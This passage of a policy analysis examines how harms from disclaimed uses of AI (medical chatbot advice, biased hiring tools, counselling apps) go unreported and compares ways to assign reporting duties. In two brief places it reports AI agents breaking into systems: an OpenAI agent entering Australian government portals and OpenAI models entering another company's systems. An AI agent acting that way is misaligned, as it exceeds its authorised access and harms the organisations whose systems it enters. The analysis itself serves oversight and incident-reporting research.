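China puts more emphasis on complaints. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer such services to the public must provide an easy way to complain, publish how they handle complaints and how long they take, and tell people the outcome. Users may also complain to the authorities about services that break the rules. The patient in Case A could therefore complain directly to the company that holds the conversation. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must keep records and report this to the authorities, but that does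 not amount to a general duty to report harm that users suffer.

In the United Kingdom, patients and health professionals can report suspected problems with medicines and medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines and devices regulator. The scheme accepts reports about software and apps that are medical devices, and its form is simple and familiar to the public. But whether a general chatbot counts as a medical device is an open question, as it is in the United States, because British device law also relies on the purpose the manufacturer intends.

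Australia may go further. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into government systems, including a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September by e-mailing a general public inbox. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another is to explore protections for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator, with legislation due in Parliament in 2027.

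The recommendation on mandatory reporting covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents by AI agents but is explicitly not limited to them. Australia could therefore write a duty broad enough to include a patient's hospital stay or a biased hiring tool. But the government's list of possible obligations is aimed at AI companies, so the recruitment firm in Case B, which has the rejection records, might still have no duty to report.

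## Which harms never become reports

Drug companies have 15 days to report a harm, hospitals have 10 working days and New York allows 72 hours, but each period starts only when somebody learns of the harm. If nobody does, even a well-drafted duty produces no report, which is probably the usual outcome when a disclaimed use of AI causes harm.

### Four steps from harm to report

A harm becomes a report only if someone notices it, links it to the AI system, finds somewhere to report it, and files the report. Some harms drop out at each step, so the losses compound. The rates below are made up and only illustrate this effect.

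| Step | Share that gets through | Harms left from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone notices the harm** | 30% | 3,000 |
| **They link it to the AI** | 20% | 600 |
| **They find a channel** | 25% | 150 |
| **They file a report** | 40% | 60 |

Only 0.6% of the harms are reported, although no single step loses more than 80% of the harms that reach it. Better forms would not recover most of the unreported harms. If everyone who linked a harm to the AI found a reporting channel and used it, there would be 600 reports, or 6%. The other 9,400 harms are never linked to the AI, so no one knows there is something to report.

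A developer might also search its own conversation logs and find 5% of the harms, or 500. If the log search and the reports are independent, three of those 500 are also among the 60 reported harms, so 557 harms, or about 5.6%, come to light. Of these, 497 are known only from the logs, and they become reports only if the developer passes them on.

Independence here means that a reported harm is no more likely than any other to show up in the logs. That assumption is doubtful. A user who returns to the chatbot to complain about ending up in hospital has linked the harm to the chatbot and also left a trace for the developer to find. More overlap between the routes would change the total little, but it would greatly affect any estimate of how many harms both missed.

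### Noticing the harm

Microsoft's records give some idea of how AI failures come to light. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 in the company's generative AI services, including the one that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automatic monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

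Part of the explanation is that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. One raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. That catches an outage but misses confident, wrong answers, because the calls that return them have not failed. It was often users who found invalid output from a model, which was the main symptom in 14.5% of the serious incidents the study examined in detail.

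Relying on people was also slower. Many AI incidents went to the wrong team first, and they took about 70% longer to bring under control than incidents in other services. Yet 11.0% of AI incidents were false alarms, compared with 3.8% elsewhere, so the monitors weren't simply set to alert too rarely.

These incidents were mostly slow responses and failed deployments, not injuries. The 38.3% is a share of the incidents Microsoft knew about, so it does not show how many went unnoticed by both people and monitors. The study does suggest that software built to detect breakdowns is poor at detecting bad answers, which leaves users to catch them. A business customer is fairly well placed to do so, because it can compare the output with what it expected. The adult in Case A, whom a chatbot falsely reassured about their symptoms, could not easily make that comparison, because they had asked the question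 without knowing the answer.

### Linking the harm to the AI

When someone stays at home on a chatbot's advice and gets worse, the illness already explains the decline, so doctors who diagnose pneumonia late have no reason to ask about the chatbot. The case of the man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT was unusual because his condition was so rare that his doctors had to ask where the bromide came from.

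No figure exists for how often people link a harm to AI, but the way AI harms usually surface offers a clue. In December 2025 the nonprofit The Future Society gathered 36 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society for a closed discussion in London. According to its *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. In all three, somebody has decided that AI was involved before the public hears about the incident.

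The report also describes why people who suspect the link may be unable to confirm it. Investigators often cannot tell which system was involved or how someone had modified it. Confidentiality terms in their contracts typically stop developers and deployers from looking at each other's data, so each can plausibly argue that the fault began with the other. These points were supported in a discussion, not measured, though they fit Case C well. If the counselling app gives a user dangerous advice, the cause could be the open-weight model, the app company's further training or its instructions to the model, and the user can't tell which.

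### Finding a channel and filing

Consumer surveys show where people complain when they know something is wrong. For the European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2025), interviewers telephoned about 1,000 adults in most EU countries in November 2024. About 17% of consumers had a problem with a product or service in the previous year and acted on it, and another 6% had one and did nothing.

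Among those who acted, 85% complained to the retailer or service provider, 32% to the manufacturer and 15% to a public authority. As shares of everyone who had a problem, these 2024 figures are about 63%, 24% and 11%. In the European Commission's *Survey of Consumers' Attitudes Towards Cross-border Trade and Consumer-related Issues 2023* (2023), which used interviews from late 2022, 81% of those who acted complained to the retailer or service provider and about a quarter to the manufacturer.

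People were less likely to report safety problems. In the same 2024 survey, 8% of consumers had encountered a safety problem with a product and told nobody, 6% had told the business and 1% had told the authorities. About half of those who encountered a problem told nobody, and only about one in fifteen told someone with the power to investigate.

People mostly complain to whoever they dealt with. NatCen, a British research institute, found that UK consumers who acted on a problem usually contacted the seller or service provider (75% of such incidents). The developer would therefore receive most of the complaints in Case A, where it runs the chatbot, but in Case C they would go to the app company. The 32% who contacted a manufacturer could usually read its name on the box, whereas a user of the counselling app may not know that the model has a separate developer.

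These rates are probably higher than those for chatbots. Someone with a broken kettle knows it is broken, has a receipt and may get a refund, while a person who used a free chatbot has no purchase to reverse. The reasons for staying silent would apply to chatbots too, however. Among EU consumers who did nothing about a problem, 57% thought complaining would take too long, 51% thought a satisfactory solution was unlikely, and 41% did not know how or where to complain.

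Existing channels for reporting AI problems often don't cover the harm that occurred. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, give the example of OpenAI's form for custom versions of ChatGPT, which lets users flag that one is illegal or does not work. Neither option covers a chatbot that answers politely but wrongly. Public databases accept a wider range of incidents, but Chan and colleagues point out that no government or company has committed to responding to submissions. Someone who suspects this has little reason to spend an hour filling in the form.

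### What a disclaimer adds

A disclaimer can stop a person from reporting a harm, either by offering their own mistake as another explanation for it or by giving them a reason to keep quiet.

People are ready to blame themselves even without a disclaimer. In research for the UK government, consumers largely put safety problems with products down to misuse. Of those who had experienced a problem, 30% contacted the manufacturer and 27% the retailer. If a user complains about a chatbot's medical advice and then reads that they had agreed not to rely on it, they will probably feel that the matter is closed. They may also conclude that they have no legal claim, although under the EU's new product liability rules a contract cannot remove a company's liability to an injured person. In the 2024 EU survey, a third of those who took no action were unsure of their rights.

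Fear of losing the account is harder to assess, since nobody appears to have measured it. A business whose software depends on a model would have reason to fear this, because developers do cut off customers who break their rules. The fear probably matters less for private users, although a 15-year-old who opened a ChatGPT account without a parent's permission would have to admit this to report what the chatbot told them.

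Deployers have stronger reasons to hide a disclaimed use, and better ways to hide it. A doctor who pastes a patient's symptoms into a consumer chatbot against the hospital's rules will probably leave it out of the patient's notes. The hospital then has no record that AI played a part, and the developer sees a message that looks like any other question about symptoms. If the patient is harmed, only the doctor could connect the harm to the chatbot. The recruitment firm in Case B is in a similar position, because a report about biased rejections would reveal that nobody was reviewing them. Chan and colleagues add that companies may avoid reporting because they could become associated with unsafe AI, and suggest confidential channels like aviation's.

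Missing reports can also distort comparisons between permitted and disclaimed uses. If a disclaimer halved the share of people who link the harm to the AI, from 20% to 10%, and halved the share who file, from 40% to 20%, then 10,000 harms would lead to 15 reports instead of 60. Permitted uses would appear four times as dangerous as disclaimed uses that caused the same number of harms, and the developer could conclude that its disclaimer was keeping people safe.

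### What only the developer can see

Developers that run their own services have evidence that nobody else has. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automatic checks. Fast filters screen messages in real time, slower classifiers recheck the ones the filters flag, and other software periodically reviews stored conversations for failures the filters missed.

Stored conversations are most useful after somebody has reported a harm. If a doctor tells the developer that its chatbot mistook the signs of a blood clot for a pulled muscle, the developer can search for everyone who described similar signs to the same version of the model and count how many received the same bad answer. A hospital could not produce that count, and a regulator could do so only with the developer's help.

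Developers can also overlook what is already in their records. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. An AI agent breaking into a computer is far more conspicuous than a mistaken answer about chest pain. If developers found these break-ins only once they had a reason to look, they are unlikely to have found many cases like Case A.

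Developers have published some figures on what their users write, including OpenAI's on health questions and distress. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15%, more than a million people, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Only the company that holds the conversations could have produced these figures. But they count everyone who shows signs of a crisis, without separating people who were already in crisis when they opened ChatGPT from people whose condition it made worse. Software can also flag a danger without anyone outside the company hearing of it, as allegedly happened in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

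Searching for harms that users do not describe as harms is much harder. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations about symptoms and wrongly reassures 200 people who then come to harm. A classifier that detects 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations would find 160 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in sixty flagged conversations would be a real case. Someone with medical training would have to read every flagged conversation, and often could not tell from the text alone whether the chatbot's answer was wrong. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the volume of such alerts already burdens the staff who check them.

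### What the developer cannot see

The most important fact a developer lacks is usually what happened to the user after the conversation. If a user writes that their pain has gone and thanks the chatbot, the conversation looks like a success even if the pain returns that night. The developer could ask the next day whether the user had seen a doctor, and would learn something from the replies. But users in intensive care would not reply, so the replies would make the advice look safer than it was.

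The problem grows when AI systems act for people instead of only answering them. Chan and colleagues give the example of one AI agent passing malicious code or instructions to another. The company that runs the first agent cannot observe the damage to the second.

When a model runs on the user's own computer, no intermediary sees how it is used. Chan and colleagues suggest that the people and systems that deal with an agent run this way could report what it does. That would work for an agent that sends fraudulent invoices, because the recipients would see them. It would do little for someone who uses an open-weight model at home for advice about depression, because no one else is part of the conversation.

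Conversations can also be deleted before anyone needs them as evidence. A person who has written about suicidal thoughts or an embarrassing symptom has good reason to delete the chat, and if the developer then erases its copy, neither of them can later check what the model answered. This most affects harms that take months to appear. Keeping every conversation would preserve the evidence, but it would also require storing millions of people's most private messages in case a few turned out to matter. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, which replacing names with pseudonyms does not fully remove.

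### Harms that leave no event to report

Some harms would go unreported even if everyone were honest and every channel worked, because they never take the form of an event.

**Some people are harmed because they did not seek care.** Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people that a changing mole looks harmless. It is right for 990 of them. The other ten have skin cancer, which their doctors find a year later than they might have. Nothing happens on the day of the conversation, and the doctor who eventually makes the diagnosis sees a late cancer, as doctors often do. The harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the person had made an appointment. A researcher could look for it by comparing how advanced cancers were in people who had and had not consulted a chatbot, but medical records rarely show who consulted one.

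**Slow dependence.** A lonely person talks to a counselling app every evening for a year and gradually stops seeing friends. No single conversation did the damage, and many of them may have helped. The person would struggle to date the harm on a report form, and the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) would not find the specific event they look for. Sidhu and colleagues list deciding when an incident begins and ends as one of the field's open problems.

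**Small losses spread over many people are rarely reported.** If a chatbot misstates a tax allowance and 50,000 people each lose €8, the total is €400,000. Hardly any of them will notice, and those who do have little reason to act. In the 2024 EU survey, 45% of the consumers who had done nothing about a problem said the sums were too small. A tax authority might spot the same mistake in thousands of returns, but it would have no reason to suspect a chatbot.

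Some applicants never learn why they were rejected. In Case B, suppose 500 people from one ethnic group apply through the recruitment firm, and the tool rejects 400 of them (80%) but only 60% of equally qualified applicants from other groups. At the 60% rate it would have rejected 300, so 100 people lost a chance because of the bias. Nobody, including the firm, can tell which 100 they were. Each of the 400 could truthfully report a rejection, but none could show that the bias caused it.

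Experts gathered by The Future Society disagreed about whether "incident" should cover effects like these. Some definitions include only discrete events, while others also include harms that accumulate across society without one identifiable cause. Under the narrower definitions, the reporting system would cover none of the four examples except perhaps the last.

### The missing denominator

As with drugs, even an accurate count of harms would not show how dangerous a use is without the number of people who used the system that way. For disclaimed uses, this number is rarely public.

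Suppose chatbot X has 60 reports and chatbot Y has 15. If 4 million people ask X for the kind of advice its terms warn against and 500,000 ask Y, X has four times as many reports, but Y has twice the rate, at 30 reports per million users compared with 15. Only the two developers know the numbers of users, and even they might not know the right ones, because a company that counts health conversations doesn't necessarily separate a question about what a word means from a request for a diagnosis.

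The comparison would still assume that users of both products report equally often. If X adds a prominent reporting button and the share of harmed users who file rises from 40% to 80%, its reports double with no additional harm. A regulator that ranked companies by their reports would then penalize X for making reporting easier.

Many people who stay at home after asking a chatbot about chest pain at night would have stayed at home without it. Others go to hospital because the chatbot told them to, and some of them survive as a result. These benefits are probably even less likely than the harms to reach a database, since people have no reason to file a report when advice works out. A fair estimate of the risk would need to compare people who used a chatbot with similar people who did not, much as Eguale's team in Quebec compared drugs prescribed off-label with drugs prescribed on-label.

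### Estimating the total from two lists

If two databases record the same kind of harm, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many harms both have missed. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Let N be the unknown total, n1 and n2 the number of harms in each database, and m the number in both. If the databases are independent, the share of the second database's harms that also appear in the first should match the share of all harms that the first has caught:

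m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

With 500 harms in one database, 400 in the other and 100 in both, N is 500 × 400 / 100 = 2,000. Together the databases contain 800 different harms, so about 1,200 are in neither.

For AI harms, independence is the weakest assumption, because the public databases depend on press coverage. Suppose 10,000 harms occur and newspapers cover 500 of them. Two databases each pick up 40% of the covered harms, choosing independently, so each has 200 and they share 80. The formula gives 200 × 200 / 80 = 500, which is the number of harms that newspapers covered. The estimate leaves out the other 9,500 because they had no chance of entering either database.

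The estimate falls further if both sets of editors prefer the same dramatic stories. If the two databases shared 160 entries instead of 80, N would be 250, fewer than the newspapers actually covered. The AIID and the AIAAIC repository also aren't independent for a simpler reason, which is that AIAAIC is one of the AIID's largest submitters.

Failing to recognise that two entries describe the same harm has the opposite effect, making m too small and N too large. Finding only 50 of the 100 shared harms in the first example would double the estimate to 4,000. Matches are easy to miss because entries may give different dates or omit the model's name. The databases must also cover the same period and use the same definition of harm, but in practice they do not.

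A developer's logs and reports from the public would be a better pair for estimating total harms than two collections of news stories. In the example that began with 10,000 harms, the logs contain 500 and the public reports 60, with three in common, and 500 × 60 / 3 gives the true total of 10,000. But because the overlap is so small, one more shared case would lower the estimate to 7,500, and one fewer would raise it to 15,000. If people who report harms are also much more likely to have mentioned them to the chatbot, so that 30 cases overlap, the estimate drops to 1,000, a tenth of the true figure. The two sources together would still contain 530 different harms, compared with 557 before.

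Lists compiled from very different sources reduce this problem. Wei and Heim describe how US reports of pesticide harm come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, medical laboratories, hospitals and state governments, among others. Hospitals, crisis lines, insurers and developers could each keep a similar list of harms involving AI. With three or more lists, statisticians can also test whether two of them tend to catch the same cases and adjust for it. They would still have to match entries without exposing patients' identities, and no list would include a late cancer diagnosis that no one connected with a chatbot.

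## How the duty to report could be divided

Reporting rules cannot capture a harm that nobody connects with an AI system. Even when somebody makes the connection, the law often gives no one a duty to report the harm. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the mandatory rules in the EU, California and New York leave the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide outside any reporting framework.

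Legislators who want to close that gap have four main options. They can put the duty on the developer, the deployer, or both, or they can create an independent body that takes reports from anyone and collects the records itself. This section compares the four using the same threshold for a report, which is a death, a hospital stay, or a pattern of unlawful discrimination.

### The developer reports whatever it learns

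Under this design, a developer would have to report every serious harm it learned of, including harm from uses that its terms forbid. Drug companies already have to do this for off-label prescriptions. If the patient in Case A complained about the chatbot's false reassurance, the developer could not ignore the complaint, even though its terms warned against relying on the chatbot for medical advice.

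*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes much the same, because developers have the most technical insight into how their systems fail. Neither proposal deals with disclaimers, so legislators would have to add a rule that the duty to report applies even to uses the developer disclaimed. GovAI also puts the duties on developers. It wants them to plan how to fix each failure and someone to check that they carry out the plans.

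The main reason to place the duty on developers is that a regulator can supervise a few dozen of them far more easily than millions of businesses. A developer can also connect complaints from many users about the same fault. But it usually knows least about what happened after the conversation, and under both hybrid proposals the businesses that build on its model could choose not to report. Gailmard and colleagues list "integrators" among the voluntary reporters, so the recruitment firm in Case B would have no duty. Gailmard and colleagues would also start with a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, though they say existing risks like bias are no less important.

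In the California study, Bommasani and colleagues would consider exempting a developer from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. The exemption would work badly for disclaimed uses because it could remove reports about the uses a developer is least likely to have tested.

### The deployer reports first and passes the case up

American hospitals report most device injuries to the manufacturer, and the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider of serious incidents. If disclaimed uses were handled the same way, the recruitment firm in Case B and the app company in Case C would report first, and the developer would then add what it knows about the model.

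Existing law supports this design more than proposals for new law do, but the reasoning behind it is common. Liu and Liu argue that accountability for consumer health chatbots should follow operational control, with developers responsible for a model's basic safety and deployers for safeguards that depend on the setting. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, treats deployers as a source of evidence because their records may reveal failures that the provider did not anticipate in its own evaluations.

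*The Law of Stop* points out that deployers must notify the provider before the authorities, and recommends reporting serious incidents to both at the same time. The case for this is even stronger when the developer disclaimed the use. A recruitment firm that writes to the developer first is admitting the use to the company that can cut off its access, and the regulator hears about it only afterwards. The regulator could pass on the technical details without the firm's name, but a developer with conversation logs could often work out which customer it was.

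A deployer-first rule also does not cover people who use a chatbot privately. In Case A, nobody deployed the chatbot on the patient, and the hospital that treated them did not use it.

Firms could also have a duty to tell people affected by a faulty AI decision. By 2022 all 50 US states already required businesses to notify individuals when a data breach exposed their personal information, according to Gailmard and colleagues. A similar duty for AI decisions would help in Case B, where rejected applicants may not know that the tool exists. The firm could write to everyone the tool rejected during the period in question, without working out which of them would otherwise have got an interview.

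### Duties on both, with a route for private users

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose mandatory reports for certain incidents, voluntary reports for other incidents, and an accessible reporting channel for the public. They argue that each kind of reporting is inadequate alone. In American health care, for example, reliance on voluntary reports left some incidents unreported and produced data that could not be compared. They would have a single government body set minimum requirements, which agencies and other organisations could then adapt to their own fields.

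They do not specify exactly who would have to report. Their mandatory duty applies to "relevant AI actors", and the UNESCO definition they quote is broad enough to include end users as well as businesses. Any workable law would have to exempt private users, most of whom would not know they had a duty. Matias and Zhang are clearer about businesses, since they want reporting along the whole supply chain.

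Under this design, the developer and the deployer would each report what they learned, and a private user could report but would not have to. Two reports on one case are useful if they contain different facts, but a regulator might count them as two harms. Each company might also assume that the other has reported, so neither does. A shared case number would help prevent double counting. US drug law deals with the second problem by requiring a distributor that sends its report to the drug company to keep proof that it did.

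Bommasani and colleagues worry that people will tire of reporting if they have to deal with several systems. A deployer that had to file different forms with a medical regulator, an equality body and an AI office would have good reason to complain. Gailmard and colleagues recommend extending existing systems where possible, so that a failure in an AI medical device would be reported the same way as other device failures. That works less well for a chatbot that its developer says is not a medical device, because no existing system covers it.

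### An independent body takes reports and collects the records

Under the other designs, the person who reports also has to supply most of the evidence. An independent body could accept a short account from anyone and then obtain the rest of the evidence itself. In Case A, the patient would describe the conversation and the hospital stay, and the body would ask the developer for the transcript, the model version and any warnings.

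Several proposals contain parts of this design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) calls for a national hub for voluntary reports that would cover illegal discrimination, among other harms. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) is about pooling reports from individuals to find harms that no one had thought to look for. Drug regulators find safety signals this way. The approach would suit Case A because forty reports about the same model might justify a search of the developer's logs, while a single report proves little.

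It is hard to decide how much power such a body should have. Wei and Heim found that when companies must report to the government, a regulator usually receives the reports. Regulators can act on what they learn, and letting the public report to them has improved product safety. But a regulator may avoid inviting reports that could make its own work look bad. Agencies without the power to punish can more easily win the trust of people who report, as NASA has done in aviation. An AI body would need some power, because the recruitment firm in Case B is unlikely to hand over its rejection records voluntarily. Legislators could let the body demand records and leave penalties to other regulators. The firm would still worry about what those regulators might learn, so the law would have to specify what the body may pass on to them.

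Views differ on how much a reporting system would cost. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that it may not need massive new spending or a new agency, because governments can build it in steps and work with partners. After a computer worm disrupted the internet in 1988, for example, the US government set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to security incidents. Bommasani and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that the US system of mandatory reports on cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be greater. The Stanford paper probably assumes a system that mostly receives reports. A body that has to obtain records and investigate would cost more.

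Politics may be a greater obstacle than money. McGregor notes that the US consumer product regulator had to fight for its authority to collect and publish hazard data, and that opponents still contest that authority. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "misuse" and "safety incident" and start with voluntary reporting.

### The three cases under each design

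| Case and design | Who reports | What they know | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: developer** | Developer, if the user complains or its own checks find the case | The conversation, the model version and the terms | The hospital stay, unless the user mentions it |
| **A: deployer first** | Nobody | – | The whole case, even if the hospital knows about the chatbot |
| **A: both** | Developer, if it learns of the harm; user or hospital if they wish | The conversation and possibly the outcome | Cases in which nobody suspects the chatbot |
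| **A: independent body** | User, family or doctor | The outcome, then the conversation once the developer supplies it | Unsuspected cases and deleted conversations |
| **B: developer** | Developer, in the unlikely event that it learns of the bias | The text that passed through its API | The applicants' ethnicity and what the firm decided |
| **B: deployer first** | Recruitment firm, then developer | Every decision, and rejection rates if the firm calculates them | Everything, if the firm does not look or hides what it finds |
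| **B: both** | Firm; developer, if it learns of the bias; applicants if they wish | The decisions, and perhaps how the model treats other customers' applicants | The pattern, if neither company compares rejection rates |
| **B: independent body** | Applicant, employee or anyone else who is suspicious | The full pattern, once the body has the firm's records | Firms that nobody suspects |
| **C: developer** | Model developer, in the rare event that someone tells it | The licence | Nearly everything |
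| **C: deployer first** | App company, then model developer | The conversation, if the app keeps logs | Harms that users never mention |
| **C: both** | App company; model developer, for complaints that reach it; users if they wish | The conversation, and complaints about other apps on the same model | Harms from apps whose owners do not comply |
| **C: independent body** | User, family, doctor or app company | Reports from several apps on the same model | Logs that the company did not keep |

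The choice of design matters most in Case B. If the whole duty falls on the firm, an applicant who suspects bias can do little, because the firm is then the only source of evidence and has the most to lose. With an independent body, one suspicious applicant or uneasy employee might be enough to start an inquiry. In Case A, the choice between the last two designs matters less than whether the patient thinks of the chatbot as a possible cause at all.

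### When reporting costs more than silence

A firm that cares only about money will report a harm if reporting costs less than the penalty it expects for staying silent:

R < p × F

If a regulator has a 2% chance of discovering an unreported harm and the penalty is $10 million, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the firm will report only if doing so costs less than that. California cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. At the same 2% chance, the expected penalty is only $20,000, which a company might easily spend on lawyers to prepare the report.

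For a firm like the one in Case B, reporting costs much more than the paperwork. Suppose the report costs $20,000 to prepare, and the rejected applicants could win $2 million if they sued. If reporting raises the chance of a successful suit from 5% to 30%, it adds $500,000 in expected damages, for a total cost of $520,000. With a $10 million penalty and a 2% chance of discovery, staying silent has an expected cost of only $200,000, so the firm would not report. To change its decision, the government could raise the penalty above $26 million or the chance of discovery above 5.2%.

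A safe harbour instead lowers the firm's cost of reporting. Suppose it limited how applicants could use the report, so that their chance of a successful claim rose only to 13%. Reporting would then cost the firm $180,000, and it would report. The applicants could expect $260,000 in compensation. Without the safe harbour, the firm would not report and they could expect only $100,000. A safe harbour can therefore leave victims better off, even though it weakens their claims, when the firm would otherwise not report. If the firm would have reported anyway, the safe harbour leaves them worse off, because they could have expected $600,000 without it.

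Many managers report because they think it is right, and others stay silent out of embarrassment even when reporting would be easy. The model leaves out both motives, but it shows why heavy fines may achieve little when discovery is unlikely.

Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery without raising the fine. Bommasani and colleagues cite a survey of several jurisdictions, including the United States and the EU, which found that many whistleblower protections focus on violations of the law. They suggest that legislators consider protecting reports about a wider range of conduct. Wider coverage would matter for disclaimed uses because breaking a developer's terms is often legal. An employee who reveals that the counselling app in Case C ignores its model's licence might have no protection unless the app also breaks a law.

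Governments can also create incentives to report. Gailmard and colleagues suggest giving participants access to combined industry data, benchmarking reports or technical help. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a kind of bond for a voluntary scheme. A developer would pay a sum before joining and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. If it hid a harm, it would lose money it had already paid, so nobody would have to sue to collect it, but someone would still have to find out about the harm.

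### Rewarding firms that don't look

Most reporting duties begin when a company learns of a harm, which gives companies a reason not to look for harms. Suppose a developer could review a sample of its health conversations for $300,000 and expects to find 50 serious harms, each of which would cost $20,000 to investigate and report. The total would be $1.3 million. If the law penalises only the concealment of known harms, the developer would pay nothing if it skipped the review. It would also lose the chance to fix the fault, but much of the benefit from a fix would go to its users.

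Lawmakers could instead penalise a company for harms it should have known about. If the developer in this example faced a 10% chance of a $20 million penalty for failing to look, its expected loss would be $2 million, which is more than the cost of reviewing the conversations. American aviation uses a similar test for the deadline on pilots' reports. This standard suits Case B well because the firm has the records, the comparison is simple, and discrimination in hiring is a well-known problem. It is harder to apply to Case A because people will reasonably disagree about how many private conversations a developer should read. In Case C, the developer of the open-weight model could probably show that it had no way of knowing.

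A duty to keep logs is easier to obey because the law can list what to keep. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and GovAI wants lawmakers to specify what developers of the most capable models must preserve. Keeping logs does not require a company to look for harm, but an investigator may read them later, so harm is more likely to be discovered and the company cannot count on remaining unaware of it. Logs also let an honest company establish what its system did.

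A safe harbour alone would not solve the problem, because a company that never looked for harms would have none to report. It would be more useful combined with a standard based on what the company should have known. A firm would then get some protection if it checked its rejection rates, found a bias and reported it promptly, but none if it never checked. Gailmard and colleagues would withhold protection for wilful negligence or misconduct. If knowingly breaking a developer's terms always counted as misconduct, the firm in Case B could never qualify, however promptly it reported. Legislators could avoid this by judging the firm's conduct towards the applicants and disregarding the breach of contract.

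Liu and Liu would limit any safe harbour for consumer health chatbots to operators with independently verified safeguards and monitoring, and would pair it with insurance or another form of compensation for people who are harmed. These conditions would protect users better, but a small app company could find the verification too expensive and decide not to report harms.

### Is it fair to a developer that forbade the use?

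A developer can reasonably ask why it should pay for reports about customers who broke its rules. If 500 businesses ignore its ban on automated hiring decisions, the developer pays to report the resulting harms, while the businesses may pay nothing.

The reply is that a duty to report is much smaller than a duty to compensate. The developer would pass on facts it already had, and a no-admission clause like the one in drug law would make clear that reporting was not an admission of fault. The report could help the developer by showing that it had prohibited the use and acted when it found out. The developer may also be the only party that can search for other people who received the same bad answer.

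An exemption for disclaimed uses would also be easy to exploit, since any company could add a disclaimer to its terms. Liu and Liu want oversight of health chatbots to depend on what a system enables people to do, regardless of how its maker describes it. Under that approach, the makers of two chatbots that answer the same questions about symptoms would have the same duties.

A developer might try to remove the remaining unfairness by making customers pay the cost of its reports. Google's licence for its health models already makes users cover its costs from certain regulatory proceedings. Terms like these would discourage deployers from telling the developer about a harm, so a law that relied on deployers to do so might have to forbid such terms.

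### Too many trivial reports

Bommasani and colleagues warn that reporting systems with broad criteria have sometimes made useful reports hard to find among unhelpful ones. They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and reviewing it regularly.

The number of reports from disclaimed uses would depend mostly on how many people complain. If four million people a day asked a chatbot for health advice despite warnings in its terms, and one in 10,000 later told the developer about a hospital stay, the developer would receive 400 reports a day, or 146,000 a year. NASA received 8,846 aviation reports in February 2026, a pace of about 115,000 a year, and analysts read each one. A national body could therefore handle the volume, although a medical case might take longer to assess than a minor aviation incident.

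What a reporting system leaves out matters more than the need to narrow it. A system limited to cyberattacks and rogue agents would receive few reports and would exclude all three cases. A system limited to serious outcomes would include Case A and Case C but leave out embarrassing or mildly wrong answers. Legislators could copy the drug rule's two schedules, with prompt individual reports for serious harms and periodic totals for the rest. The totals matter because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, some argue that harms that look insignificant one at a time can be severe together.

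### Reading private conversations

People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring how companies train their models, and that the law in this area is less developed than the technology. Removing names only partly protects privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or combined data.

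If the developer had to report only what it learns from complaints and from checks it already runs, it would not have to read any more conversations. A user who presses a report button can decide whether to attach the transcript. With the user's permission, an independent body could request one conversation instead of receiving millions in advance.

Stronger rules make the conflict harder to avoid. Penalising developers for what they should have known encourages them to read more conversations, and a duty to keep logs creates more private material that thieves and courts could obtain. Liu and Liu propose setting retention periods for health conversations according to their sensitivity. In one of their four tiers, the company would keep the content only as long as a safety audit or legal duty requires. That is a sensible compromise for harms that appear within days, but it would lose the evidence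 when a cancer diagnosis comes a year after the conversation.

### Small deployers and open-weight developers

Gailmard and colleagues suggest varying the duties by a reporter's technical sophistication, size and access to the model's output. A five-person company has no compliance department and might need a week to complete a form designed for OpenAI. Access to output is a particularly useful criterion because it reflects what the company can know.

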